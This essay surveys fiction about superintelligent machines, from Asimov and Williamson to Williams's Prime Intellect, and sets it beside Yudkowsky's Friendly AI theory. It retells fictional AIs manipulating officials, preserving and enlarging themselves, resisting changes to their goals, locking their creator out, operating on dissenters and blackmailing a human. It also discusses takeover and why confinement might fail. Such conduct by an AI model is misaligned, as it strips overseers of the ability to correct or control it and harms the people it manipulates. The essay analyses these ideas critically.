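# The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect and other stories of runaway superintelligence

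## Machines that look after people in Asimov, Williamson, Vinge and Banks

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is a novel that the American writer Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and put online in the early 2000s. In it a computer bound by Isaac Asimov's rules for robots gains control of physical reality within hours and makes everyone immortal, whether they want it or not. Asimov, Jack Williamson, Vernor Vinge and Iain M. Banks had already written about the novel's central question of what becomes of people once far more capable machines look after them.

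The machines in these stories range from a mining robot no smarter than its owners to superintelligences, which are far more capable than any human or group of humans at nearly every mental task. The stories differ on the machine's goals, how fast it gains power, and what people can still decide afterwards. AI researchers call an AI's rise from roughly human ability to overwhelming power "takeoff", and it may take minutes, years or decades.

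### Asimov's Laws

Asimov wrote against an older kind of robot story, in which the creature destroys its maker. He called that plot the Frankenstein complex and, as Stoddard recounts in *Perfect Servants* (2006), put the fear behind it down to ignorance and superstition. His own robots have their good behaviour built into their brains. He spelled out the rules in "Runaround", a magazine story of 1942 that Asimov collected in *I, Robot* (1950):

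1. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

In "Runaround", the ranking fails. Two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Michael Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still circling the pool, and when the men get near, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan to them.

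Powell works out why. In a robot's brain each Law is a pull of a certain strength, and the ranking holds only because the higher Laws normally pull harder. Donovan gave his order casually, so the Second Law pulls weakly. Speedy's model costs as much as a battleship, so the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law. Volcanic gas near the selenium pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron. The danger therefore pushes Speedy back with a strength *D*(*r*) that rises as his distance *r* from the pool shrinks, while the order pulls him forward with the same strength *O* everywhere. He advances when *O* is larger and retreats when *D*(*r*) is larger. Where *D*(*r*) = *O* he can do neither, and the points at that distance form a ring around the pool.

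The engineers first try to increase the danger by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away from the gas until it thins, then drifts back to his ring. Since more gas would only move the ring, Powell walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes and calls for help. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy carries him into the shade. When Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool, this time with orders to get the selenium at all cost, the trip takes forty-two minutes.

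In this story, people lose control of only one machine, and two men who know the rules regain control by reasoning about them. Powell had ridden out on an older robot designed never to move without a rider. When it sees him in danger, it comes after him without one and ignores his order to stop. The Laws require this because they rank protecting people above obeying them. It is only a nuisance on Mercury, but the same ranking could lead to a greater loss of control elsewhere.

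In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in the book, it has become a form of government. Four vast computers, known as the Machines, plan the economy for a world of 3.3 billion people, and war, famine and unemployment are over. The Machines came into use gradually and by consent. Mathematicians designed a robot brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and continued for ten steps, until no human could check the result.

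Then small things go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal runs two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain falls behind. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, discovers that executives involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit the system, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

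Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, tells him that the plan cannot work. When an executive disobeys a Machine, it learns how far he strays and in which direction, and adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. Disobedience therefore cannot explain the errors, and she infers that the Machines intend them. Each error has led to an opponent of the Machines losing his position. Calvin reasons that because the Machines serve everybody, their First Law is "No Machine may harm humanity". Economic dislocation harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines would cause more of it than anything else. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." The First Law thus gives priority to self-preservation, which normally ranks last among the Three Laws.

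People in AI now call such a system an optimizer. It searches for whatever actions best achieve a fixed goal, including actions its makers did not foresee. The Machines, for example, put Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant out of business without being told to. They did it as gently as they could, and he found a lesser job with the competitor.

Byerley objects that Calvin is guessing, and she is. Her best direct evidence is a Machine's reply to a question about the steel figures, "The matter admits of no explanation", which she takes for a refusal to upset anyone. But Byerley can no longer tell a faulty Machine from one that is managing him. If she is right, he says, mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, climate and war had always decided. But the weather, unlike the Machines, has no aim and does not adjust itself to defeat a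 particular politician's plans. The condition Calvin describes can fairly be called loss of agency, because people's choices no longer decide anything important, however comfortable their lives are. Byerley finds it horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov gives her the last word.

Asimov returned to the idea thirty-five years later in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, turn Calvin's reading into the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the First and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. A robot may now sacrifice a person for the species, but harm to humanity is far harder to judge than harm to a person, because humanity is an abstraction and its good lies centuries off. Giskard, who can read and adjust minds, allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, reasoning that people driven off the planet will settle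 the galaxy. He cannot be certain of this, and the doubt destroys his brain.

### Williamson's humanoids

Williamson answered Asimov's robot stories while they were still coming out. His novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, and Robert Silverberg reprinted it in *Men and Machines*. Stoddard points out in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that Williamson looked at Asimov's helpful robot from a different side rather than reviving the hostile one.

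Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new building on a vacant lot. In its window is a small, black, beautiful machine under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids call this their Prime Directive, and it is their only goal. The next morning, one of them is waiting at his office with a document that signs over his property in exchange for their service. Every household in town is getting a free trial. By evening, one of his salesmen has quit because his humanoid told him he didn't need to work, and the bank has refused Underhill credit. A humanoid has pulled him over for running a stop light, and another is at his kitchen door, reaching for his hat. The humanoids have used no violence, and their paperwork is in order. Central, a single brain on a planet 109 light-years away, controls all the units and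 has already done the same thing on many worlds.

His wife's new lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to be the inventor. Sledge's discoveries in physics had led to a war that ruined his planet, and he came out of it with no faith left in human beings. He built machines that would save people from themselves, and he built Central to resist interference by anyone. For years he was delighted with the result. Then a stranger climbed through burning mountains to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away to an operating room, and when Sledge next saw him he was grinning in bed, unable to recall why he had come and very fond of humanoids. Sledge went to see what they had done with the world:

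- They had declared most active sports too dangerous.
- They had banned science, because laboratories can produce hazards.
- They rationed alcohol and supervised sex.
- They kept anything lethal out of reach, since suicide plainly broke the Directive.

People who stayed unhappy got drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. Stoddard adds that Underhill's own wife was not allowed to read novels, because they were full of unhappy people in danger.

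Sledge tried to change the Directive but could not, because Central's whole design was based on it and Central existed to defend it. The attempt on his life only persuaded the humanoids that their defences were too weak, and they shipped the whole population, Sledge included, to other planets. At the end of the story, he and Underhill aim a home-made weapon at Central, but the weapon fails. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and remembers none of it. Underhill goes home and sits with folded hands, since there is nothing left for him to do.

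No earlier story is closer to Williams's plot than Williamson's story of the humanoids. In both, an inventor commands a machine to protect people, the machine does so with a power nobody can match, and the inventor cannot call it back. Both machines rule openly, unlike Asimov's, and neither lets people choose to die. Prime Intellect can permit much more than the humanoids can, because it can undo injuries that they have to prevent.

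In *Perfect Servants* Stoddard remarks that Asimov's Laws and Williamson's motto amount to the same instructions but lead to opposite worlds. The difference seems to lie in how small a risk counts as harm and how much power the machines have to enforce the rules, neither of which the rules specify. The robot that ignored Powell's order had a dying man in front of it, while the humanoids apply the same priority to kitchen knives and can enforce it. Stoddard prefers a political reading, in which both sets of machines represent the planned economy that Asimov welcomed and Williamson feared. This fits the plots, since the Machines plan an economy and the humanoids expropriate Underhill's trade. But it doesn't account for the grinning assassin, because no planning ministry of 1947 could make its opponents glad that they had lost.

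### Vinge's Singularity

Asimov and Williamson knew their machines' goals because the machines' fictional makers had written them down. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, doubted that a human author could say what a much greater mind would want. He used the term "the Singularity" for the point at which such minds make the future unpredictable to us. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, he told Kevin Kelly that beyond this point "things are completely unknowable".

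In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred people have spent the twenty-third century in stasis fields, inside which no time passes, and they emerge to find the Earth empty. Vinge never settles what happened. Some of the survivors believe that aliens or a war exterminated everybody. Others point to how fast technology was accelerating just before the end, and think that humanity turned into something with no further use for the planet.

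In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge gets round the difficulty of writing about superintelligence by inventing a galaxy whose physics allows greater minds farther from the centre. Superintelligences, called Powers, live at the edge, and recognisable characters can live further in. Human researchers exploring an ancient archive wake a hostile Power, the Blight. It escapes their control within days, kills another Power, and spreads by taking over people's minds and using their bodies as its own. It has no interest in looking after anyone. The heroes cannot bargain with it, and they put their hope in a countermeasure smuggled out of the same archive.

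Vinge (1993) explained the reasoning behind the novels in *Technological Singularity*, an essay that began as a paper for a NASA symposium. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from people closely joined to machines, or from biology. He argued for a sudden runaway by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each change on living creatures, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials at much higher speed would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and it could work on designing better minds. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than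 us at all such work would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Each generation would arrive sooner than the one before. Vinge thought that the first step might surprise the researchers who took it, and that the human era might be over a month or two later, or even a day or two later.

A runaway requires the improvers' ability to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of further improvement. Vinge allowed that this might not happen. A minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, which would make the computers of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. If so, progress would level off, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway.

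Vinge did not think people could keep a runaway superintelligence locked up if one arose. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they would find a way out. Such a prisoner only thinks faster than its captors, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ from human intelligence in kind, as human intelligence differs from a dog's, and a thousand years of dog thoughts would never add up to a human one.

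Vinge also distrusted built-in rules like Asimov's. He argued that rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Speedy illustrates the loss of ability, since a robot with no concern for its own safety would not have stopped at the ring, but Vinge himself offers it only as an opinion. Competition would favour the dangerous models only if rivals had time to build them, and in the runaway Vinge describes they would not. If takeoff lasts a day or two, the first machine to become superintelligent has no competitors, whatever its rules, which is the situation Williams later imagined.

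People in Vinge's account can influence the outcome only by setting the starting conditions. He compares this to starting an avalanche, and admits that nobody may know which push is the right one. Even the best outcome troubles him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", and one that kept growing would end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it had been.

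### Banks's Minds

Banks, a Scottish novelist, set most of his science fiction in the Culture, the most benign version of that future. He told Jude Roberts in 2010 that he had been imagining it since at least the 1970s, and in August 1994 he had a friend post a guide to it, *A Few Notes on the Culture*, on the internet. The guide describes a civilisation of thirty trillion people with no scarcity and no laws. Most of them live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the Orbitals.

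Other AIs design Banks's Minds, within broad limits, to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy their own thinking, but give them no Prime Directive. Banks relies on this design to answer the fear that a machine would fill the universe with copies of itself, saying that an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. That is true of minds that can be bored, as the Minds can because their designers made them curious, but an optimizer with some other goal would have no reason to agree.

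The Culture's history has no takeoff either. AIs joined the Culture at about the time it moved into space, some nine thousand years ago, and have cooperated with its humans since. Banks concedes that the founding was more troubled than the later Culture would suggest, but he declines to describe it, leaving out the years in which the partnership could have gone badly wrong.

Humans have a say in the Culture's decisions partly as a courtesy. Anyone may call a vote on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. A supervising machine then usually carries out the decision, with humans on a rota as liaison officers. Humans count for less aboard ships, which do not need them. Their status there is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when humans suggest a detour to watch a supernova. *The Ambiguous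 Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, says outright that the Minds govern. Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes David Pattie's remark that in the novel *Excession* the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later objected to the whole arrangement on similar grounds.

Banks argues that these people are still free because they can refuse and they can leave. Nothing in the Culture is compulsory, including living forever. Most people choose to die after three and a half to four centuries, while others choose biological immortality or have themselves stored until something interesting happens. Citizens may also join another civilisation, and whole populations have left. When the Culture voted to fight the Idiran War, the minority declared itself neutral, and millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals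 never fully came back. Williamson's Underhill had none of these choices. An individual who leaves the Culture must give up its technology, though, and Contact, the section that deals with other societies, supervises their arrival elsewhere and can interfere later.

*The Player of Games* (1988) tests that freedom. Jernau Morat Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored at home. Contact wants him to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that picks its emperor through a very complicated game. He hesitates until a small, bad-tempered drone tempts him into cheating in a match and threatens to expose him. The Culture has no laws, and the usual penalty is that people stop inviting you to parties, so exposure is a serious threat, and Gurgeh goes. He reaches the final and beats the emperor. The empire then falls apart, as Contact's secret service had intended from the start, and a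 great deal of torture and slavery ends with it.

Gurgeh could have said no at every stage, though he would have faced a disgrace that a machine had arranged for him. He was free by Banks's test, which does not require that he knew what he was agreeing to. In the novel's closing lines the narrator, the drone who kept him company in Azad, signs off with its full name, which reveals that it was also the blackmailer. Banks gives no sign that Gurgeh ever finds out.

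## How Prime Intellect takes control and why it breaks down

Williams, a programmer in New Orleans, outlined the novel in 1982 but put it aside until 1994 because he didn't know how to end it. In *Technical Background*, a set of notes on the book, he says he never tried very hard to publish it, partly because he disagreed with its bleak view of people and technology. But according to openlife.cc's *Stephen King, the tip model, and the job market*, he tried many times and no publisher would take it. The novel came out free on Kuro5hin, a discussion site where he wrote as localroger, in either 2002 or January 2003, depending on the source.

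Williams estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people read the novel to the end, and they sent him $760 in tips. A reviewer on the technology site Slashdot, loucura!, gave it eight out of ten in February 2003. Marc Donner reviewed it in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2004. He called it creative and well written, though flawed, and ranked it among the more important fiction about the Singularity. Williams warns readers on its home page that the book contains extreme sex and violence.

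### From a threatened shutdown to control of matter

The second chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* introduces Lawrence, a university researcher who builds talking computers that obey the Three Laws. Each machine stores what it learns in a Global Association Table, a web of linked concepts that it writes for itself. Lawrence can query the table one entry at a time with a program called the Debugger. He keeps the source code secret because he knows the military wants it. He also believes that removing the Laws would probably leave a machine unable to reason or speak English.

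ChipTec, a chip manufacturer, has discovered that certain components can signal to each other instantly, without anything crossing the space between them. This Correlation Effect works only up to about six miles, too short a range to help reach the stars, but it is very useful inside a computer whose processors spend most of their time waiting to communicate with one another. ChipTec gives Lawrence ten million processors that use the effect, and eleven months later he switches on Prime Intellect.

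Because of the First Law, Lawrence soon loses some of his authority over Prime Intellect. After a man fires a rifle at him in a television studio, Prime Intellect refuses to appear on stage with him again, even when he orders it to, much as the old robot on Mercury ignored Powell's order to stop. Lawrence thinks of deleting the link in its table between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine's first independent act to do so. When two military men, Blake and Mitchell, come to see him, he realises that they staged the shooting to test the Law. They have no use for a computer that puts lives above orders. ChipTec's managers, who have spent $126 million and want results, decide to close the project in two months.

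Prime Intellect learns of the deadline by amplifying the far end of a secretary's phone call. For weeks it had been trying, as a low priority, to fit the Correlation Effect into known physics. Now its own existence and Lawrence's job depend on finding a practical use for the chips, so it asks for ChipTec's test data. Lawrence takes the classified papers from a colleague's filing cabinet and holds each sheet up to its camera. In less than a minute, Prime Intellect works out that physicists have misunderstood quantum mechanics for decades, builds a replacement theory, and sees that its own chips could move matter. It tries this on Lawrence's briefcase, which appears half a metre above the table and then crashes onto it because Prime Intellect has forgotten to hold it up. When Mitchell storms in, Prime Intellect sends him back to the administration building without asking, then says it will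 explore the area.

Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old cancer patient in a hospital less than two kilometres away, has just been given far too much morphine. One of her nurses, AnneMarie Davis, had been stealing her painkillers for years, so Hubert's chart showed a tolerance she did not have. Her heart stops while Prime Intellect is reading the sign outside the hospital.

Prime Intellect does not know how a human body works, but the First Law forbids it to let Caroline die through inaction. It scans Davis for comparison and squeezes Caroline's heart in the same rhythm. It then traces the drip back to the syringe, identifies the drug from the drops left inside, and spends three minutes removing every molecule of it from her body. Next it removes her tumours. Caroline is still frail, and Prime Intellect cannot watch over her and study physiology at the same time. One of its programs, which only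 looks for new connections between ideas, now produces the idea that a machine able to move matter could enlarge itself.

Prime Intellect repairs some reject silicon crystals in the back of the building and copies its own circuits through one of them. This gives it a block a metre long that is nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. The work takes about fifteen minutes, and the checks take five more. Prime Intellect is now what AI theorists call a seed AI, a machine that can improve its own design and so start a takeoff.

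Prime Intellect enlarges itself because a patient would otherwise die, not out of ambition. Williams says that it cannot feel greed, envy or pride, and that curiosity is its only human emotion. The threat of closure had given it a selfish reason to study the chips, but not to enlarge itself. Asimov's Calvin had argued that the First Law could make self-preservation a machine's first duty, and in Williams's novel the same Law makes growth a duty too.

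Prime Intellect's duty continues after Caroline is out of danger. It uses its new capacity to read the hospital's medical encyclopaedia and learns that she is simply old, and that everyone else will also age and die. Once it can prevent deaths from old age, each one becomes a harm that it has allowed, so every increase in its power adds to the harms it must prevent. It also replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, so when Blake orders a nuclear strike on the site, he finds that there are no nuclear weapons left.

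Williams decided late to make the takeoff this fast. He recalls that in the 1982 outline, it took a couple of thousand years to get from the chips to control of the universe. He also had to assume that the universe is itself a big computer, which a clever enough program could alter from within. Intelligence alone would not have been enough. If physics had contained no such loophole, the same minute of thought would have produced a better theory but would not have moved the briefcase.

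### Lawrence's three restrictions

While Prime Intellect is out exploring, Lawrence opens the Debugger and tries to add three rules. Each would make something a First Law violation of the second degree, one step below directly causing a death:

1. Changing a person's position, body or any other characteristic without permission.
2. Interpreting the contents of a person's mind in order to understand or predict behaviour.
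3. Using any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission.

The machine accepts the first two but rejects the third because of "an existing First Law conflict". Lawrence checks the registers that record how strongly each Law is acting and finds a huge First Law compulsion. He then remembers that Prime Intellect is already keeping somebody at the hospital alive, and it will not accept a rule that could make it stop. Because any new rule has to pass a check against the First Law, Lawrence can limit the machine's duty to rescue people only when nobody needs rescuing.

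The first rule should have caused the same conflict, since Caroline is unconscious and has not agreed to have her tumours removed. Williams does not explain why Prime Intellect accepted it. Perhaps Lawrence added the rule before Caroline's heart stopped, and Prime Intellect later decided that her death would be worse than treating her without permission.

The only remaining way to stop Prime Intellect is to cut its power at the circuit breakers in the basement, and Lawrence thinks there is a good chance they would still work. He knows what may happen if he leaves them alone, but he cannot bring himself to kill something he loves and has spent his life making. He admits to himself that he built it for the glory. ChipTec's president has a different reason for keeping the power on, since cutting it would probably destroy a very valuable technology.

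Blake and Mitchell find Lawrence on a park bench and demand that he shut down Prime Intellect. By then, mirrored boxes the size of cars are multiplying above the grass. Lawrence tells them where the breakers are and wishes them luck. Mitchell tries to shoot him, but Prime Intellect makes the gun vanish from his hand. This alters Mitchell's surroundings without permission, which the third rule was meant to prevent.

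During the rescue, Prime Intellect also restricts Lawrence's access to the Debugger, so he can still look at its mind but can no longer change it. Centuries later, he tells Caroline that he would have shut it down if he had suspected how much power it would collect. But he did suspect this for some minutes, and instead of shutting it down, he went outside to smell the grass.

### The Action Potential

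Soon afterwards, Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with a simulated one, an event called the Change. Almost six hundred years later Caroline, young again and unable to stay dead, crosses an ocean in a home-made boat to confront Lawrence, who she assumes controls the machine. In the seventh chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, he explains that he can only watch it and shows her how it decides when to act.

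For any possible action, Prime Intellect estimates the harm under each Law if it acts and the harm if it does not. It divides the first figure by the second:

*A* = *H*(acting) / *H*(not acting)

Lawrence calls *A* the Action Potential. If *A* is 3, acting would do three times as much harm as doing nothing, so the machine does nothing. When *A* falls below 1, the machine has to act. Most decisions are easy because *A* is either very large or very small.

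Decisions are difficult when the Action Potential is near 1. Lawrence wants to see the code that Prime Intellect rewrote for itself at the time of the Change, and the Action Potential for showing him is 1.065. Prime Intellect judges that showing him and refusing would both be extremely harmful, but that showing him would be about 6.5 per cent worse, so it refuses. The ratio doesn't show how large the harms are, and a small error in either estimate would reverse the decision. The rule also ignores uncertainty, so at 0.999 Prime Intellect must act even if both estimates are guesses.

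### Who counts as human

To estimate harm to humans, Prime Intellect has to identify them. At first this was simple, because humans had human DNA, a sufficiently complex brain and the use of language. After the Change, people turned themselves into animals or gave up bodies altogether. Lawrence thinks the machine now identifies humans by their history, as beings who began in a human body and who, whatever form they have taken since, if any, still have desires and ask for help with them. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws require Prime Intellect to serve humans and it recognises humans as the beings it serves. Lawrence agrees that this is the problem.

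Wireheaders are one case in which Prime Intellect doubts whether people are still human. They have their brains' pleasure centres stimulated directly, to the exclusion of everything else. Lawrence's second rule stops Prime Intellect from working out which neurons do what, but people can still name a neuron and ask for it to be stimulated. Some have found the right neurons this way and never stop. Davis is now one of them, and Caroline drove her to it. Prime Intellect still classes wireheaders as human, but if they no longer are, it has in effect allowed them to die and helped them do it.

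The other doubtful case is alien life. At the time of the Change, four hundred worlds besides Earth were inhabited, with a far larger population than Earth's. Prime Intellect shut them all down because aliens might one day learn to do the same to humans. Lawrence calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm". He had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens, so Prime Intellect gave their loss no weight against even a tiny risk to people. He insists that the worlds are only inactive. Caroline asks how likely they are to start again, and when he says "Not much", she says that they are dead.

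These two cases make it hard for Prime Intellect to keep believing that the Change was right, because either way of defining "human" increases the harm from leaving the Change in place. If the definition is broad enough to include a bodiless mind or a person living as an animal, it begins to include the aliens, which means the Change stopped four hundred worlds full of people. A definition narrow enough to exclude the aliens may also exclude the wireheaders, which would mean the Change has been killing the people it was meant to help.

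Asimov's Zeroth Law would not have helped Prime Intellect here, although one reader who commented on loucura!'s review thought it would have resolved much of the machine's dilemma. A law that protects humanity needs a definition of humanity, and Prime Intellect was already thinking of the species when it shut down the aliens.

### Arguing the figure down

Lawrence asks the Debugger for the Action Potential of reversing the Change. The value has been falling for 590 years, including a sudden drop from 37 to about 12 when Davis became a wireheader, and is now 4.6. Caroline realises that Prime Intellect can hear her and starts talking to it.

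| What happens | Action Potential afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before Caroline speaks | 4.6 |
| She says that she has not been human since the Change, because humans need something to struggle against | 3.8 |
| She says that reversing it might make some people human again, though not those like Davis | 3.2 |
| She says that nobody comes back from wireheading, and that Prime Intellect will have to help more and more people into it | 2.8 |
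| She says that, given enough time, everybody will end up there | 1.4 |
| She concludes that the Change will cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence orders Prime Intellect to stimulate his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Until the last line, Caroline and Prime Intellect only talk. She tells it very little that it could not have worked out for itself, yet in about five minutes she raises the figure almost to 1. Her opening claim is only an opinion about herself, but it counts as evidence because Prime Intellect has no fixed test of who is human and has to rely partly on what people tell it.

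The biggest drop, from 2.8 to 1.4, follows her claim that everybody will eventually become a wireheader. Because people are immortal, this follows if each person has a fixed chance *p* of starting in any given year and nobody ever stops. The chance of not having started after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero however small *p* is. If *p* is one in ten thousand, half of all people will be wireheaders after about seven thousand years.

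But the yearly chance of giving in need not stay fixed. The people who hold out longest are likely to be those who dislike the idea most, and if their chance falls quickly enough, some of them will never give in. Prime Intellect is supposed to be far cleverer than Caroline, but it does not raise this objection.

The final step takes an order from Lawrence as well as an argument. Prime Intellect has carried out the same order for many others, and obeying it now would turn its own maker into the kind of creature Caroline has been describing. The figure falls past 1.000 and stops at 0.999.

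Prime Intellect must now reverse the Change but can't, because there are not enough resources to restore the old universe, as Lawrence has already warned Caroline. He has also told her he worries that any figure close to 1 could trap the program in a loop, where starting to act shifts the figure back above 1 and stopping pushes it below again. Speedy also got stuck where two of the Laws balanced, but his ring was stable, and he could run round it for hours without harm.

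In the original computer, the part that judged the Second Law would have crashed on one processor. Prime Intellect would have given the problem to more processors, which would have crashed in turn until none were left. It is now a network of billions of copies arranged in ranks, and only a higher copy can restart one that fails. No copy can restart the one at the top, and if it fails, every copy below it fails too. The top copy is also the one that reports to Lawrence, so it is the one Caroline has been talking to.

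Williams does not think AI will develop the way the novel describes. Lawrence writes and debugs a mind like any other large program, which Williams says was how nearly everyone in the 1970s and early 1980s expected AI to be built. By the time he wrote his notes, he thought such machines would need something like a childhood, and that their makers would find out which training methods worked without designing the result. He doubts those makers would understand a mind well enough to install anything like Lawrence's registers. He kept the registers because the plot needed them, since Caroline can tell which of her arguments are working only by watching the number fall.

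Williams's *Prime Intellect and the Singularity* describes an ending in which Lawrence and Caroline find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal again. In Williams's account, another day of life is worth working for because they cannot be sure of getting it.

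## Friendly AI theory and Friendship is Optimal, 2001 to 2012

When Williams put his novel online, a few people were already treating the kind of accident it describes as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build a "Friendly AI", a machine that would stay good for people however capable it became. He ruled out safeguards that rely on the AI being slow-witted or believing something false, because such safeguards would stop working as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

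### Goals that an AI can correct

Yudkowsky understood the appeal of Asimov's Laws. A flat ban on killing leaves no loophole for a machine to misuse. But he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it and knows what it means. A ban with no exceptions would forbid the injection before anyone had considered that question.

The right action can also depend on facts the programmers don't have. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A programmer from either party might write that party's answer into the traffic computer as a law. It would be better to give the computer the aim of preventing accidents and let it find out which side is safer.

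His design therefore puts goals in levels. The top level is a "supergoal", Friendliness. Everything else is a subgoal, which the AI pursues only as long as it expects the subgoal to serve the supergoal. Driving on the right has no value of its own, so the AI would stop doing it if this turned out to cause more accidents. Such a system can fail if a subgoal overrides the purpose it was meant to serve. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computing equipment to do so, killing everyone.

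The supergoal can be wrong too, and here the design departs furthest from Asimov. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as its best estimate so far of what its programmers were trying to describe, and it treats what they tell it as evidence. Suppose it has several hypotheses about what they meant. It gives hypothesis *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and under that hypothesis an action *a* has the value *V*ᵢ(*a*). The action's overall value is then

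*V*(*a*) = Σ *p*ᵢ *V*ᵢ(*a*)

The AI might be 90 per cent sure that its programmers would welcome some drastic improvement, worth 1, and 10 per cent sure that they would think it a catastrophe, worth −100. The expected value of going ahead is then 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so the AI should hold off and ask them. The same uncertainty gives it a reason to let them edit its goals, since a correction brings it closer to what it is trying to do. Williamson's Central, whose Prime Directive was fixed, could only treat its inventor's attempt to change the Directive as an attack.

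Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was, and that would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy to build it on. He presented this as an ideal to have in mind before making any compromises. He thought compromises might be unnecessary. The Riemann story alarms people only because they all recognise the outcome as unfriendly, he reasoned, and an AI that fully understood how they make that judgement could make it too.

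An AI can understand a judgement without acting on it, though, so its designers have to build in the link between understanding and acting. The AI also needs some way to tell a real correction from one it has talked its programmers into, because their approval is worthless as evidence if the AI can produce it at will.

### Williams on his own machine

In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay he added to the novel's website, Williams judges his machine by this theory. He calls Prime Intellect under-engineered because the Three Laws don't distinguish between the short-term goals of a particular job and the supergoals that give a mind its ethics and its reason for existing. Prime Intellect has goals based on what people want at the moment, but no ethical system. He says this would be enough for a computer built to pass for human in conversation, but not for one with godlike powers.

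Williams blames Lawrence, who in his view doesn't have much of an ethical system either. Lawrence works in the 1980s and cannot have read Friendly AI theory, but Williams thinks nobody needs theory to see the danger of letting such a machine get out of control when you might have stopped it. Lawrence had also designed Prime Intellect so that he could have installed a better ethical system.

The theory could have changed Prime Intellect's decision to shut down the alien worlds. A machine built to Yudkowsky's plan would have had to consider whether a definition of "human" written for a laboratory computer was meant to decide what happened to other planets.

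Williams doubts that better goals would be enough. However intelligent a machine is, it will make mistakes unless its knowledge and control are both perfect, and he expects real machines to run into physical limits long before they reach Prime Intellect's level. In his short story "Passages in the Void", the machines are completely friendly, but humanity still dies out because of an unlucky error. He argues that the damage a mistake can do grows in proportion to the power behind it, so a machine that becomes a thousand times more powerful has to make mistakes a thousand times less often to keep the expected damage the same. He therefore wants a machine's ethics to include rules for managing risk.

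Williams also found it "entirely unconvincing" when singularity enthusiasts told him that they would find fulfilment in ever greater intelligence. He had spent time in casinos with professional card counters, who had mastered blackjack so completely that they could hardly hide their boredom while tens of thousands of dollars an hour went back and forth. They knew from their spreadsheets that they would come out ahead. Williams concludes that people enjoy finishing a task because it changes them, and that power, which makes tasks easy, does not by itself make them happy.

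Immortality makes this worse, because someone who keeps growing forever eventually runs out of room. Williams thinks any stable arrangement would therefore also need some "un-growth", perhaps gradual forgetting or a periodic reset, which people would hate. A machine could instead rewire them to be content with an unchanging life, but he regards that as what the novel's wireheaders do to themselves, and he doesn't count them as still existing.

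This leads him to a second reading of his own ending, in which Lawrence and Caroline seem to have broken Prime Intellect and become mortal. He imagines an unwritten ninth chapter where they wake up in the simulation again. Prime Intellect would then have caused the apparent breakdown itself, having learned that it cannot rely entirely on people's own ideas of what they need. He adds that Caroline would be furious, and that the machine might have to make her forget.

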